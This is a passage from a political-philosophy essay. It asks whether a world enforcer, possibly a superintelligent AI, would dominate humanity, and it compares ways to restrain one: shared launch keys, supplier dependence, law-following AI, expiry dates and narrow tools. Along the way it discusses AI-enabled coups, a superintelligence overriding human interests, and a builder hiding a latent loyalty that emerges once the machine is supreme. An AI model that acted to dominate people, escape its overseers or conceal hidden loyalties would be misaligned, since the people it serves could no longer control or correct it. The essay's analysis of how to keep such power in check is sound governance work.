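Luck avoids disputes between religions by using the philosopher Richard Swinburne's description of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, from which Swinburne derives perfect goodness. Luck finds no difference between God and the machine that would clear God of the charge of taking away people's freedom. God's goodness is no more of a safeguard than the machine's friendliness, people could not overthrow him, and they would fail the eyeball test in his presence. God also cannot want to do wrong, yet believers regard him as an agent, which weakens Sparrow's doubt that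 machines with fixed motives are agents. Luck adds that a decent person may be unable to want to torture a child and is no less of an agent for it.

Luck responds by rejecting the first premise, at least as it stands. He imagines two futures. In one, a superintelligence that cannot act against human interests helps people become rich and decadent. Afraid of losing what they have, they destroy or subjugate every other civilization in the galaxy. In the other, the superintelligence can act against human interests and stops them. The second future is clearly better, although the superintelligence in it dominates humanity. Luck concludes that people should want *optimal* freedom, meaning as much as they can have while something could still interfere for the right reasons. He compares this to the philosopher Anca Gheaus's view that parents should have some dominating power over their children,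 because the children would otherwise miss out on intimacy and adequate care.

The comparison with God will not trouble anyone who is happy for God not to exist. It also depends on God being good, which believers take as given, whereas engineers would have to make a superintelligence good. Parents are a better comparison in this respect because they are imperfect, but courts can remove a child from a cruel home, and children grow up. Luck himself is not especially confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master.

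His second future is nevertheless close to the best case for a minimal singleton. The machine needs only one rule, against exterminating others, and its builders would not have to settle every other question about what is good. But the example shows only that domination can be worth accepting, not that it is harmless. *Domination and Enforcement*, a paper on freedom and the state, similarly calls the justification of state enforcement, so far as it succeeds, an unfortunate fact.

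### Whether a narrow mandate makes a difference

A kindly master might promise in writing to interfere only if his slave picks up a knife. The slave would have more peace of mind, but he would be no less a slave unless someone could hold his master to the promise. An enforcer's mandate is the same kind of promise. Domination depends on what the enforcer could do and who controls it, so a narrow mandate does not by itself answer Sparrow's objection.

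Limiting what a singleton can do, and not just what it is mandated to do, would answer the objection that unused power takes away freedom. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, distinguishes dominating a single choice from dominating a person. The second matters most, and it occurs when someone has uncontrolled power over another's basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house, meeting other people and making contracts. Building a plague weapon is not a basic liberty, so a device that could only disable plague weapons would dominate nobody in this sense, however reliably it worked. Pettit gives the example of lifesavers hired by a council to patrol a beach, with a set plan for each of a few emergencies. They would dominate the bathers only if they had some further power, such as an unlimited right to decide who may swim.

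An enforcer could rarely be much like a lifesaver. It would have to make its own plans against inventive opponents, and the strength it needs to defeat them has many other uses. Its mandate might still affect how much it dominates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that domination comes in degrees, and Simpson lists some of the factors, including how easily the powerful could interfere and how important the choices are. An enforcer without censors or tax collectors would need time to recruit them or order governments to supply them. This delay would give people a little more security, but only if they could use it to act against the enforcer.

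### Carter and Kramer on probability

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend freedom as non-interference, hold that freedom depends on how probable interference is, so an unused power does not in itself take it away. Simpson reports Kramer's example of a gentle giant who could overpower everyone around him but lives alone, gathering food and meditating. Kramer says that the giant dominates his neighbours but leaves their freedom intact. Simpson remarks that the example poses little threat to republican freedom in practice, because there are no such giants, and a state could protect people from one if there were. No state, however, could protect people from a minimal singleton.

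In *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, Carter and Shnayderman (2018) add that if merely possible constraints count, unfreedom is everywhere, since almost anyone might do almost anything. They are criticizing a conception of freedom midway between the liberal and republican ones, but critics make the same complaint about Pettit. He answers by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you whenever it likes, which is a fact about the power it actually has. Or it may be possible *that* an agent with such power will one day appear, which should worry you only to the extent that it is likely. An enforcer that already has its weapons is clearly an example of the first kind.

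Suppose two equally strong enforcers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of misusing their power in any year. The first is restrained only by its own kindness, and the second by locks to which its subjects hold the keys. Either restraint might fail. If only the probability of interference matters, people are equally free under both. A republican would say that they are much freer under the second, because the first could turn on them without having to overcome anything.

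This disagreement has only a limited effect on what anyone should do. If misuse were permanent, the same yearly risk would give the woman with 1,000 choices an expected loss of about 49 of them over a century, so even someone who counts only probable interference has reason to worry about a lasting enforcer. The probability of misuse would also be very hard to establish from the enforcer's record, and people can check the limits on its power more easily than its motives. *Being Free, Feeling Free* (Laborde 2024) brings the two sides closer by treating republican unfreedom as subjection to a *risk* of arbitrary interference and by asking, in some circumstances, which beliefs about that risk are warranted.

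### Simpson's objection

Simpson argues that if uncontrolled power takes away freedom even when nobody uses it, no one who lives among other people can be free. He imagines a slave with three masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave single-handedly, but any two together are. In one version, a hostile master is looking for a partner and the other two refuse out of kindness. The slave is plainly at the mercy of those two. In the next version, all three are kind. Simpson thinks the slave is still at their mercy, because he would be wise to stay on good terms with them and only their goodwill protects him. But as Hobbes observed, everybody lives among people who could overpower him by joining forces, and this is true even of kings and generals.

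Pettit cannot easily deny that loosely connected people have such power, because his own theory relies on it. The state protects citizens from one another, and the people prevent the state from dominating them by being ready to resist it. No citizen can overthrow a government alone, so this power must belong to many people acting together. But people who could overthrow a government could also overpower any one of their neighbours. Every individual is therefore dominated, either by the people or, if the people lack this power, by the state. Simpson concludes that freedom has to rest partly on other people's virtue, which Pettit's theory does not allow.

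In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) reply that people who might act together do not yet have the power to do so. Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two people who live nearby could overpower her. Two neighbours chosen at random do not dominate her, even if both secretly want to attack her. They would also have to know of each other's wish, know that they both knew, and have an obvious plan for meeting and acting. In a healthy society, even asking around for a partner would be risky.

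Lovett and Pettit agree that when people do have this shared knowledge and a plan, they dominate others whether or not they act. Their example is a Black customer entering a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, where every white customer knows the others will help throw him out if one of them tells him to leave. They think citizens of a good democracy can be ready in the same way to resist an unconstitutional government without being ready to attack a random person. The customs that prepare them to resist also make such an attack harder, because others would condemn anyone who called for it.

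This answer works well for joggers, but it leaves much unsettled about how much protection is enough. In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, Moen (2023) finds that republican freedom may be attainable, but that its requirement of protection is too vague for a definite verdict. The answer is also less reassuring for a small country. Governments have embassies, military staffs and standing alliances, so they can often learn each other's intentions and plan together far more easily than strangers in a park can, and a great power may not need partners at all.

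Simpson would therefore see an enforcer as one more power, though much the greatest, added to the many groups people were already exposed to. Lovett and Pettit would see many of those groups as only potential masters and the enforcer as an actual one, because it has the weapons, knows what it can do and is ready to act. Their reply allows for republican freedom in ordinary life, but it makes an enforcer look worse by comparison.

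### Kolodny's alternative

Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misidentified what is wrong with being a slave. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people have a claim not to stand beneath anyone else in a social hierarchy. Pettit explains that for Kolodny an imbalance of power makes someone an inferior only if the stronger person uses the power or welcomes having it, or the weaker one submits to it, for instance by feeling afraid or grateful. The imbalance is also less objectionable if it is brief, limited to a few matters or easy to escape. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), Kolodny calls the concern with domination an "unstable amalgam" of two other concerns, one about protection from invasion and one about social hierarchy.

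Kolodny holds that only natural persons can be one another's superiors or inferiors, so an AI with nobody behind it could not be anyone's superior. People might still fear an invasion by it, but they would have no complaint about rank. They could have that complaint against human commanders. Kolodny says of the state that it is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people", and so is an enforcer's headquarters. On his view, then, a machine could spare people one of the wrongs of a human enforcer, provided that no company or council was giving it orders.

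Pettit objects that Kolodny makes the complaint depend too much on how people feel and behave. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If rank were the only problem, it might be enough for Torvald to be kind and regret his power, and Nora would have a weaker case for changing the law. The objection matters for one kind of singleton Bostrom imagined, which people might hardly notice. If no person controlled it and nobody knew it was there, nobody would feel inferior to it. Pettit would say it dominated them anyway, just as someone can be in another person's power and discover it only years later.

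Both complaints seem justified in some cases. Kolodny explains well why a human commander's power would be insulting as well as dangerous. But if a hidden machine could rearrange everyone's life tomorrow, people would still have reason to want some control over it, even if its power did not insult them.

### One master in place of many

An enforcer that can defeat every coalition could remove much of the power people have over one another, but it would itself have power over all of them. States already do this on a smaller scale. Pettit uses *dominium* for domination by private people, which the law reduces, and *imperium* for domination by the state that makes the law. Whether a world enforcer would reduce domination overall depends on which powers its rule takes away. The table describes an enforcer whose only rule is that no state may invade another.

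| Power | Without the enforcer | With the enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong states over weak ones | Can invade, or cut off trade | Can only cut off trade |
| Alliances over single states | Can invade together once they have a plan | Can only cut off trade together |
| Governments over their citizens | Depends on how well citizens control them | The same, if the enforcer stays neutral |
| The enforcer over everyone | None | Could interfere in almost anything |

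Suppose there are 190 weak states, each of which three strong states could invade, and ten strong states that nobody dares to invade. This makes 570 cases in which one state has the power to invade another. The enforcer would end all of them but add 200 new ones, because it could invade every state. Each weak state would then have one power able to invade it instead of three, while each strong state would have one instead of none. Strong states would therefore have the most to lose, and a founder would most need their consent.

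Counting a state's masters doesn't measure how complete their power is. A weak state with three strong neighbours can sometimes ask one for help against another, but nobody could help it against the enforcer. Three rivals who watch one another may leave a weak state more freedom to act than a single master would, but it might also be crushed in a war between them.

If the enforcer banned only one kind of weapon, the trade would look much worse, because strong states could still invade with other weapons. All 570 cases would remain, and the enforcer would add 200 more. A narrow mandate limits what the enforcer should do, but it also limits how many other masters the enforcer removes. But if the weapon were a plague that each of 800 people could release at will, each would hold power over the other 8 billion, and an enforcer that stopped them would replace 800 masters with one. The republican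 case for a minimal singleton is therefore strongest where individuals can acquire that kind of power, and weak otherwise.

### What control would have to mean

Republicans would not have this complaint against the enforcer if the people subject to it controlled it. In Pettit's account, citizens control the state when they have an equal share of influence over what it does and that influence does not depend on the state's goodwill. Elections provide some of this control, but the final guarantee is that the people could resist a government that ignored them. People under a minimal singleton could not have that guarantee, because the singleton must be able to defeat any resistance.

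Control would have to come earlier, by making the enforcer unable to act without its subjects' cooperation. Simpson's example is a nuclear launch that needs three officials to turn their keys at the same moment, so that none of them has the power alone. If an enforcer's weapons needed keys held by representatives of many peoples, its commanders could not interfere with anyone at will. The result could still be a singleton, because the key-holders would belong to its highest decision-making agency. The republican argument establishes some of what an institution would have to achieve, but not whether any institution could make such an arrangement last.

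The control must work whatever the enforcer or its commanders come to want. A machine that obeys a council out of loyalty fails this test, just as a slave would not become free if his masters kindly gave him a vote. The control must also cover everything the enforcer can do, including acts far outside its mandate. The subjects must share it fairly, because if five governments held all of it, they would be masters of the rest.

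Sharing a power to stop the enforcer is safer than sharing a power to direct it. If a majority could order an attack, everyone in the minority would have a new master, which is Simpson's objection in another form. Key-holders who could only stop the enforcer could not use it against anybody, though they might leave someone without its protection.

Simpson and Kolodny also doubt that a tiny share of influence amounts to control. One person among 8 billion would have almost no effect on what the enforcer did, even if everyone had an equal share. Pettit answers that nobody can ask for more than an equal share without dominating others. Lovett and Pettit note that some republicans don't require each person to exercise control herself, and accept suitable legal limits or control by others who make common cause with her. A world institution may not be able to offer more than that.

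Even this much control would weaken the enforcer. If a majority of the key-holders can stop it by refusing to turn their keys, a majority that wants the forbidden weapon can do so and then build the weapon. The enforcer could still defeat any smaller coalition, but its rule would hold only as long as most of its subjects wanted it to.

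## Ways to keep such an enforcer to its mandate

Constitutions usually restrain rulers because someone could punish a ruler who ignored them. The heaviest punishment is overthrow, and nobody outside a minimal singleton could overthrow it. Keeping it to a narrow mandate therefore requires either restraints that don't depend on a stronger rival or an enforcer that is less than supreme.

### Why rulers usually keep to limits

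In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast modeled respect for rights as a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler moves first, and either respects both groups' rights or takes something from one or both. The groups then decide at the same time whether to challenge him. A group that challenges him loses something whether or not the challenge works. If only one group challenges, the ruler stays in power and keeps what he took. If both do, he gains nothing and falls from power.

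Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, turned the game into a laboratory experiment. In their version, taking from a group costs it 6 and brings the ruler only 3, because half of what he seizes goes to waste. If a challenge costs 1, the groups face these losses once the ruler has taken from both:

| | B gives in | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
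| **A gives in** | A loses 6, B loses 6 | A loses 6, B loses 7 |
| **A challenges** | A loses 7, B loses 6 | A loses 1, B loses 1 |

Both groups do best if they challenge together, but neither wants to challenge alone, so they need to agree in advance on what counts as going too far. In Weingast's account, a constitution or a pact between leaders can help by drawing a line that everyone recognises. A narrow mandate would work well as such a line. If an enforcer may only close plague laboratories, everyone will know that it has broken its charter when it closes a newspaper.

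The line is useful only if a joint challenge can succeed. Let *s* be the probability that it does. A group that expects the other to challenge gains by joining in if 6*s* > 1, so *s* must be above one in six. For the ruler, let *V* be the value of staying in power and *G* what he could take. If he expects both groups to challenge, he respects their rights when

*V* > (1 − *s*)(*V* + *G*), which means *s* > *G*/(*V* + *G*)

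With *V* at 12 and *G* at 6, the ruler holds back only if *s* is above one in three. If *s* is zero, the ruler chooses between 12 and a certain 18, while the citizens choose between losing 6 and losing 7, so they give in. The ruler then has no reason to hold back and the citizens have no reason to resist, and both reasons disappear well before *s* reaches zero. A minimal singleton's task is to keep *s* as low as possible, at least against outsiders. The model leaves out conscience, and an enforcer might still behave well out of kindness, but its subjects would have nothing else to rely on.

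A ruler can also divide his opponents by robbing one group and sharing the proceeds with the other. In theory, repeating the game should discourage this, since the favoured group may be the next victim. Cason and Mui found that leaders in their repeated games still did it at least half the time. The leaders could see who had resisted and targeted them next. When the experimenters shuffled the players' labels each round, so the leader could not tell who had resisted, the favoured players became significantly more willing to help the victims. In an earlier experiment, Cason and Mui let the citizens send each other non-binding messages about their plans. The leader left everyone alone in 25 to 37 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of message, compared with 7 per cent without messages.

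Laboratory games with small payoffs are a poor guide to how large these effects would be in politics, but they suggest which conditions help people resist. An enforcer with surveillance in every country could see who had resisted and read their messages.

Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, described the underlying dilemma that a state strong enough to protect people's rights is also strong enough to violate them. His remedy was a kind of federalism, which he credited with much of the success of limited government in England and the United States. Regions that run their own economies compete for people and money, and the centre cannot easily take control of them. A minimal singleton could allow that competition in most matters, but not over its own rule, which has to be the same everywhere.

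### De Jasay's doubt

In *The State*, the economist Anthony de Jasay doubted that any state can bind itself. He argued that if a constitution only records the existing balance of force between a government and its subjects, then that balance, rather than the constitution, restrains the government. If the constitution promises more than that, the government will eventually reinterpret, amend or disobey it. De Jasay disliked the popular comparison with Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens safely and could not untie himself. He compared the government instead to a lady in a chastity belt who keeps the key on her bedpost, because a government that controls all law enforcement can always release itself.

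De Jasay returned to the problem in *Government, Bound or Unbound?* (2008), an essay in the online magazine Cato Unbound. A rule needs a second rule to punish anyone who breaks it, the second needs a third, and so on. The chain has to end with someone who has the power to punish, and if that is the king, he must enforce the law against himself. De Jasay thought a constitutional court does not solve this, because it must be either part of the state or subject to it. He pointed out that the US Supreme Court obstructed some of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal laws until 1937 and then backed off. He also thought that nothing in the French constitution could have stopped the socialist majority of 1981 from nationalising the banks, because everyone understood that the Constitutional Council might not survive if it threw out the bill. In fact the Council did object to part of the bill in January 1982,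 and the government had to pay the shareholders more. The banks were still nationalised, but the case shows that even a court without soldiers can sometimes change the terms of what a government does.

Two replies in the same magazine, Cato Unbound, explain why real governments are more restrained than this argument suggests. Michael Munger, in *Can an Omnipotent Government Make a Rock Bigger Than It Can Lift?* (2008), argued that limits serve a selfish ruler's interests. If a king can cancel any promise, lenders demand ruinous interest or hide their wealth. Gerald Gaus, in *Our Moral Sense and the Extensive State* (2008), answered that governments run into limits when they clearly violate most people's moral views, as the US government did when it tried to permit torture. He thought states keep growing largely because most people approve.

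Both replies assume that the ruler needs other people's money or cooperation. An enforcer that could supply itself and use machines as staff would need neither, so the obvious way to restrain it is to keep it dependent on other people.

### Divided command and staff who can refuse

If an enforcer's weapons work only when several people agree, none of them can misuse the weapons alone. For example, five key-holders might decide independently, each with a 20 per cent chance of obeying an unlawful order and a 95 per cent chance of obeying a lawful one.

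| Keys needed | Chance that an unlawful order succeeds | Chance that a lawful order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | Almost none |
| Three | 6% | 0.1% |
| Four | 0.7% | 2% |
| Five | 0.03% | 23% |

If the enforcer needs four of the five keys to act, violators can block it by winning over any two key-holders, and if it needs all five, one bribe is enough. The figures also depend on the key-holders deciding independently. If one commander appoints all five, they may well give the same answer to every order, in which case the extra keys add little protection.

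Key-holders also need a reason to defend the arrangement. *Guarding the Guardians* (Guimaraes and Sheedy, 2015) models how rulers with nobody above them could bind themselves to respect other people's rights. In the model, rulers would like to concentrate power again as soon as they have made their promises. If they share power, more people benefit from the existing order and would fight to keep it, so the promises hold. An enforcer's founders could apply this by giving many countries valuable posts in its command, but the people in those posts would be reluctant to close the enforcer down once the danger had passed.

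De Jasay gave two historical examples of officials whom a ruler could not easily replace. British army officers once had to buy their commissions, which tied the army's interests to those of property owners and made it less useful to a king with absolutist ambitions. French magistrates also owned their offices, could leave them to their heirs, and came to oppose the monarchy. In 1771 the chancellor, Maupeou, confiscated the offices and gave the more obedient magistrates salaried jobs. The magistrates had no troops, so their independence lasted only as long as the crown tolerated it.

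This is why de Jasay thought people misunderstood the separation of powers. Giving judges, legislators and ministers different functions doesn't divide the armed forces, and he found it hard to imagine a single government whose parts had separate armies. An enforcer could still try to divide its forces. Suppose the strongest coalition has 1,000 units. The enforcer could have three independent services with slightly more than 500 units each, so that any two could defeat the coalition or a third service that rebelled. It would then need about half as much strength again as it would with a single service. By Lanchester's square law, two services that fought the third to the finish would have about 866 units left, so a coalition that waited could then defeat them. Two services could also conspire, and neither the third service nor the coalition could stop them alone.

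The simplest safeguard is a large staff who might refuse orders. A force that needs 100,000 people to operate can do little that most of them would find monstrous, whatever the rules about keys. Research on AI-enabled coups emphasises that AI weakens this safeguard because machines can take over the work. Founders could reserve certain jobs for humans, such as loading weapons, but this would slow the enforcer and tempt every later council to automate those jobs to save money.

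### Dependence on others for money or energy

An enforcer that owned no power stations or chip factories would have to keep its suppliers reasonably content. Suppose 20 countries each provide 5 per cent of its electricity, and it can't operate on less than 60 per cent. Any nine of them, but no fewer, could stop it by cutting off their supply. Unlike key-holders, the suppliers would not need to be inside the command or even know what it was planning.

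Dependence on others restrains an enforcer only if it can't seize what it needs. If it keeps fuel for 30 days and could capture a power station in ten, a boycott hardly matters. Munger's king was vulnerable because people could hide their wealth from him. The closest equivalent for a modern enforcer is skilled work. Soldiers could quickly occupy a chip factory, but they would still need its engineers, who might refuse to work or do the job badly. An AI enforcer that could run the factory itself wouldn't depend on them.

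The early United States shows the danger of making an enforcer depend too much on others. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, Congress had no reliable revenue of its own and relied on the states for money. Mittal, Rakove and Weingast describe how states shirked their obligations in pursuit of their own interests, and find that several features of the Articles made it virtually impossible to enforce federal measures. Even states that approved of Congress could cripple it by withholding money in the hope that others would pay.

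A founder could reduce this problem by having members pay into a fund that keeps supplying the enforcer unless nine of the 20 vote to stop. Members would then save no money by staying silent, and nine who were frightened could still cut off the supply. Their votes would have to physically stop the money, because an enforcer that held the fund itself could ignore them.

### AI built to obey the law

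*Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, including the central parts of criminal and constitutional law. Such an agent would refuse an illegal order even from its owner or a head of government. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about "AI henchmen", which would be perfectly loyal to their masters and indifferent to the law. They argue that AI agents could have legal duties without having the rights of persons, and they think the case for requiring agents to follow the law is especially strong when governments use them.

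Making an enforcer obey the law is attractive because it leaves the enforcer's strength intact. It could defeat every coalition and still refuse to arrest a journalist. De Jasay's argument about the king also applies less directly to a machine. The king unties himself because he wants to, but designers might build a machine that has no such wish. If they succeeded, the machine's own motives could keep it to its rules, and no further rule would be needed to enforce them.

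But the law may change. Much of what the Turkish government did after 2016 rested on decrees with the force of law, and an obedient machine could have carried them out more efficiently than officials did. Founders could make the enforcer's charter very hard to amend, but that would also make mistakes in the charter hard to correct.

Someone must also decide what the charter means. If the charter lets the enforcer act against an "imminent" threat and the enforcer decides what is imminent, it sets the limits of its own power. If the enforcer obeys a court, anyone who captures the court can use the enforcer. One answer is to let the court narrow the mandate or stop the enforcer, but never extend the mandate to a new field. A captured court could then switch off protection but could not order an attack. A state that wanted to build a forbidden weapon would still have a strong motive to capture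 the court.

The greatest uncertainty is whether anyone could confirm that the machine had these motives. Tests can show that it refuses illegal orders from testers, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do once it was supreme. Nobody could safely create that situation in advance, and a builder might have hidden a loyalty in the machine that would appear only then.

### A fixed end date

Founders who expect the danger to pass could give the enforcer an expiry date, as Goertzel did when he gave his AI Nanny 200 years. In the best-known example of such a limit, the Romans could appoint a dictator in an emergency for at most six months, and for about three centuries dictators generally gave up their power on time. The office then fell out of use for over a hundred years. Sulla revived it in 82 BC with an army behind him and accepted no time limit, though he later retired. Julius Caesar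 became dictator for life in 44 BC. The six-month rule had held while dictators led citizen armies on behalf of a strong senate, but it failed once generals had soldiers who were loyal to them personally.

An end date may even make a coup more tempting as it approaches. With the earlier figures for McMahon and Slantchev's model and no outside threat, the general stays loyal only if his position is worth at least half as much to him as personal rule. If most of that value lies in the years he has left to serve, it will fall below that threshold before he retires. A generous pension would help if he trusts those who will pay it after he has given up his weapons.

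An expiry date is more reliable if the equipment stops working by itself. Many nuclear warheads contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, half of which decays about every 12 years. An enforcer with such warheads and no means of making tritium would gradually lose part of its arsenal, whatever its commanders wanted. Designers could also build satellites with limited fuel, or weapons that need a new code each year from people outside the command. If issuing the codes required a vote by a large majority, the enforcer would end unless its supporters persuaded that majority every year.

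A drawback of a fixed term is that violators can wait for it to end. A state that expects the enforcer to close in ten years can train engineers and collect harmless components until then. If the danger still exists on that date, the world again has no protection, perhaps against better-prepared opponents. Extending the term would solve this, but most of the evidence that an extension was necessary would probably come from officials whose jobs depended on it.

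### Tools that can do only one thing

Limits on what an enforcer can do are more secure than limits on what it wants. The ideal tool would stop the forbidden act and be useless for everything else. Stuxnet, a computer worm that investigators discovered in 2010 and most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, came fairly close. It spread to about 100,000 computers but did almost no damage except where it found industrial controllers arranged the way Iran arranged them for its uranium centrifuges. It probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges.

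Stuxnet also shows how narrow tools fail. Iran replaced the centrifuges and was soon enriching more uranium than before. Once people had studied the worm, they could prepare for it or adapt its methods for other targets. An enforcer with only one such tool would need a new one each time its opponents changed their equipment, and a laboratory that could design new tools on demand would be much more dangerous than any single tool.

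Computer chips are a natural place for such a device, since manufacturers could build in a lock that stops very large numbers of chips from working together without permission. A lock that could only prevent enormous training runs would not affect a hospital's computers. But if the lock could turn off any chip at any time, whoever held the key could shut down hospitals, banks and power grids. This second kind of lock is easier to build and would catch more violations, so there would be steady pressure to adopt it.

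No tool of this type can force entry into a defended building. It works against a coalition only if every member needs something that the tool can disable and has no way to get a version that the tool can't disable. That may be true of advanced chips while a few companies make nearly all of them, but it isn't true of the ordinary equipment in a biology laboratory.

### Forces that must be assembled before use

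Keeping the enforcer's parts separate would also reduce its latent power. For decades China stored most of its nuclear warheads apart from its missiles, so that a launch required many people to do visible work first. An enforcer could leave its troops, aircraft and fuel with different members and bring them together only after a vote. Anyone who feared an abuse would see the preparations, and a member could prevent it by keeping its share at home.

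The United Nations tried a version of this. Article 43 of its Charter requires members to make armed forces available to the Security Council under special agreements, but no member has ever concluded one. The Council has had to ask for volunteers each time, and it has received many for peacekeeping but none that could have compelled a great power to do anything.

Assembly also takes time that the enforcer may not have. In the earlier example of a 100-day project, inspectors could safely come every 79 days. If the enforcer first needs 45 days to assemble its forces, the inspectors must come at least every 34 days. Opponents can also arm during the delay. The coalition that could grow from 50 units to 150 in ten days would reach 600 with another 45 days. So a force kept in pieces would need to be considerably larger, once assembled, than one kept ready, and it would be useless against a plague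 that someone could grow in a week.

### Enforcement by members acting together

Several proposals go further and do without a separate supreme force. The members keep the weapons and use them together against anyone who breaks the rule. Whether the result is a singleton depends on how firmly one body controls the decisions. Some are closer to an alliance, and the loosest is an ordinary balance of power.

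**The early United States.** The political scientist Daniel Deudney described one such arrangement in *The Philadelphian System* (1995) and developed the idea in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argued that between 1787 and 1861 the United States was a union that aimed to prevent both anarchy among its members and tyranny from its centre, rather than a single state or a group of independent ones. It relied mainly on dispersing arms widely. The federal army was small, and state-controlled militias held most of the fighting strength, as Madison had emphasised when he defended the proposed Constitution.

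The system could enforce a federal law when most states supported that law. In 1794, farmers in western Pennsylvania rose against a tax on whiskey. President Washington called up about 13,000 militiamen from four states, and the uprising collapsed without a battle. Because arms were dispersed, states could also refuse to help. During the War of 1812, the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut would not hand over their militias for a war they opposed. The union broke down in 1861, after the dispute over slavery had divided the states into two blocs, each with enough armed men to form an army.

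During its 74 years, the system did not protect everyone equally. Southern militias helped keep millions of people enslaved, and the central government was too weak to free them because it had been kept too weak to threaten the states. A world union on this pattern would protect governments from the enforcer but do little for people whose own governments threatened them.

**Yunker's limited world federation.** In *New Thinking on an Old Dream* (2015), the economist James Yunker wanted a world government that nobody would need to fear. Members of his proposed Federal Union of Democratic Nations could leave at any time and keep whatever forces they thought necessary, including nuclear weapons. The Union would have its own nuclear-armed force, perhaps the size of France's or Britain's. All the forces would wear the same uniform and formally belong to one Union Security Force, but a nation that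 fell out with the Union could leave and take its own troops with it.

The Union's laws would have to pass two votes in the same chamber, by a majority or perhaps 60 per cent in each. Each representative's vote would be weighted by the district's population in the first vote and by the revenue the district paid in the second. If the rich countries had 20 per cent of the people and provided 70 per cent of the revenue, they could block any law in the second vote, and the poor countries could block any law in the first. Yunker accepted that this might lead to gridlock, and replied that the present system of sovereign states has the same fault.

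Yunker admitted that his Union would not be a state in the usual sense, and proposed to redefine a state as a body resolved to keep its territory by all means short of civil war. The Union would fail at once as an enforcer, because a country that wanted a forbidden weapon could resign and build it, or build it without resigning, since members may keep any arms they choose. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, whom Yunker quotes, thought that if nations kept even a tenth of their 1960 armaments, no practicable world police could deal with a revolt. Yunker might answer that nations would never consent to a force that could. His Union is best understood as a way to build trust over many decades, after which members might agree to something stronger.

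Deudney's view of nuclear weapons falls between the two. In a passage that Yunker quotes, Deudney rejects a world state that would hold all the weapons and use them to keep disarmed countries at peace. He would leave states in place and add a system of mutual restraints on their arsenals, building on Cold War arms control. Such a system could make a sudden attack harder without giving anybody the means to conquer the world, but it would also have no means of its own to respond if a great power withdrew.

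The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published Yudkowsky's Sysop proposal under an earlier name, released a draft international agreement in November 2025 meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and supervise smaller runs above a lower threshold. Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than about 16 H100s, leading AI chips in 2023, to a place that inspectors could monitor. The agreement would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made violations harder to detect. Members could act against dangerous projects even in countries that had not joined, and could use force if milder measures failed.

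This is nearly a minimal singleton, except that it has two leading members instead of a single highest agency. The coalition would probably be strong enough to stop anyone except its own leaders. If the United States or China broke the rule, the other could threaten war but could not be sure of winning, and if they broke it together, nobody could stop them. The mandate is also broader than it first appears, because it covers what scientists may study and publish. The drafters thought the plan would work if governments adopted it at once, but conceded that new methods of developing AI could make it less effective and that the political will did not yet exist.

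**Deterrence by threatened sabotage.** In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested that rival states could restrain one another without a treaty or a common authority. A state that saw a rival racing for AI dominance could sabotage the project, first through spying and covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argued that the leading powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they recommended that states build data centres far from cities and explain in advance how they would escalate.

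The plan avoids the difficulty in Weingast's game, because one determined challenger can stop a project. If each of three rivals has an independent 40 per cent chance of stopping it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 78 per cent. But one mistaken challenger can also attack a harmless project. If each of five states has an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so each year, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 per cent a year.

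Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that helped to develop nuclear strategy, doubted the analogy with nuclear deterrence soon after the proposal appeared. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the retaliation would destroy the attacker's country. An AI project has no obvious point at which it becomes intolerable, rivals may not see how far it has advanced, and sabotage might only delay it. A state that feared sabotage could also hide or bury its computers. In a reply to critics later in 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended deterrence as the best option available. Their case is strongest while AI development needs huge, visible data centres, which is also when a negotiated agreement would be easiest to verify.

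### Three tests

The designs can be compared on whether each could detect violators in time and defeat a coalition of them, and whether the people under it could stop it.

| Design | Defeat a coalition? | Detect in time? | Can those under it stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided command and human staff | Yes, unless violators win over enough key-holders | Yes, but agreement takes time | Yes, if enough key-holders or staff refuse |
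| Dependence on suppliers | Only while enough suppliers cooperate | Yes, while its sensors have power | Yes, if it runs short before it can seize more |
| Law-following AI | Yes | Yes, if the law lets it look | Only through the law, and while its motives hold |
| Fixed end date | Yes, until the date | Yes, until the date | Only on the date, and reliably only if its equipment expires |
| Single-purpose tools | Only if violators can't do without what the tools disable | Needs separate monitoring | Partly, by replacing the equipment; there is less to stop |
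| Forces assembled before use | Yes, if enough members contribute | Only for slow projects | Yes, by withholding a share |
| Early United States | Only if most states help | Open defiance, but not secret work | States could; enslaved people could not |
| Yunker's federation | No | No, since members may arm freely | Yes, by leaving |
| Draft agreement on superintelligence | Yes, unless a leading power is in it | Probably, while training needs many chips | A leading power could; small states could not |
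| Threatened sabotage | It could delay one | Uncertain | There is no single enforcer to stop; rivals can retaliate |

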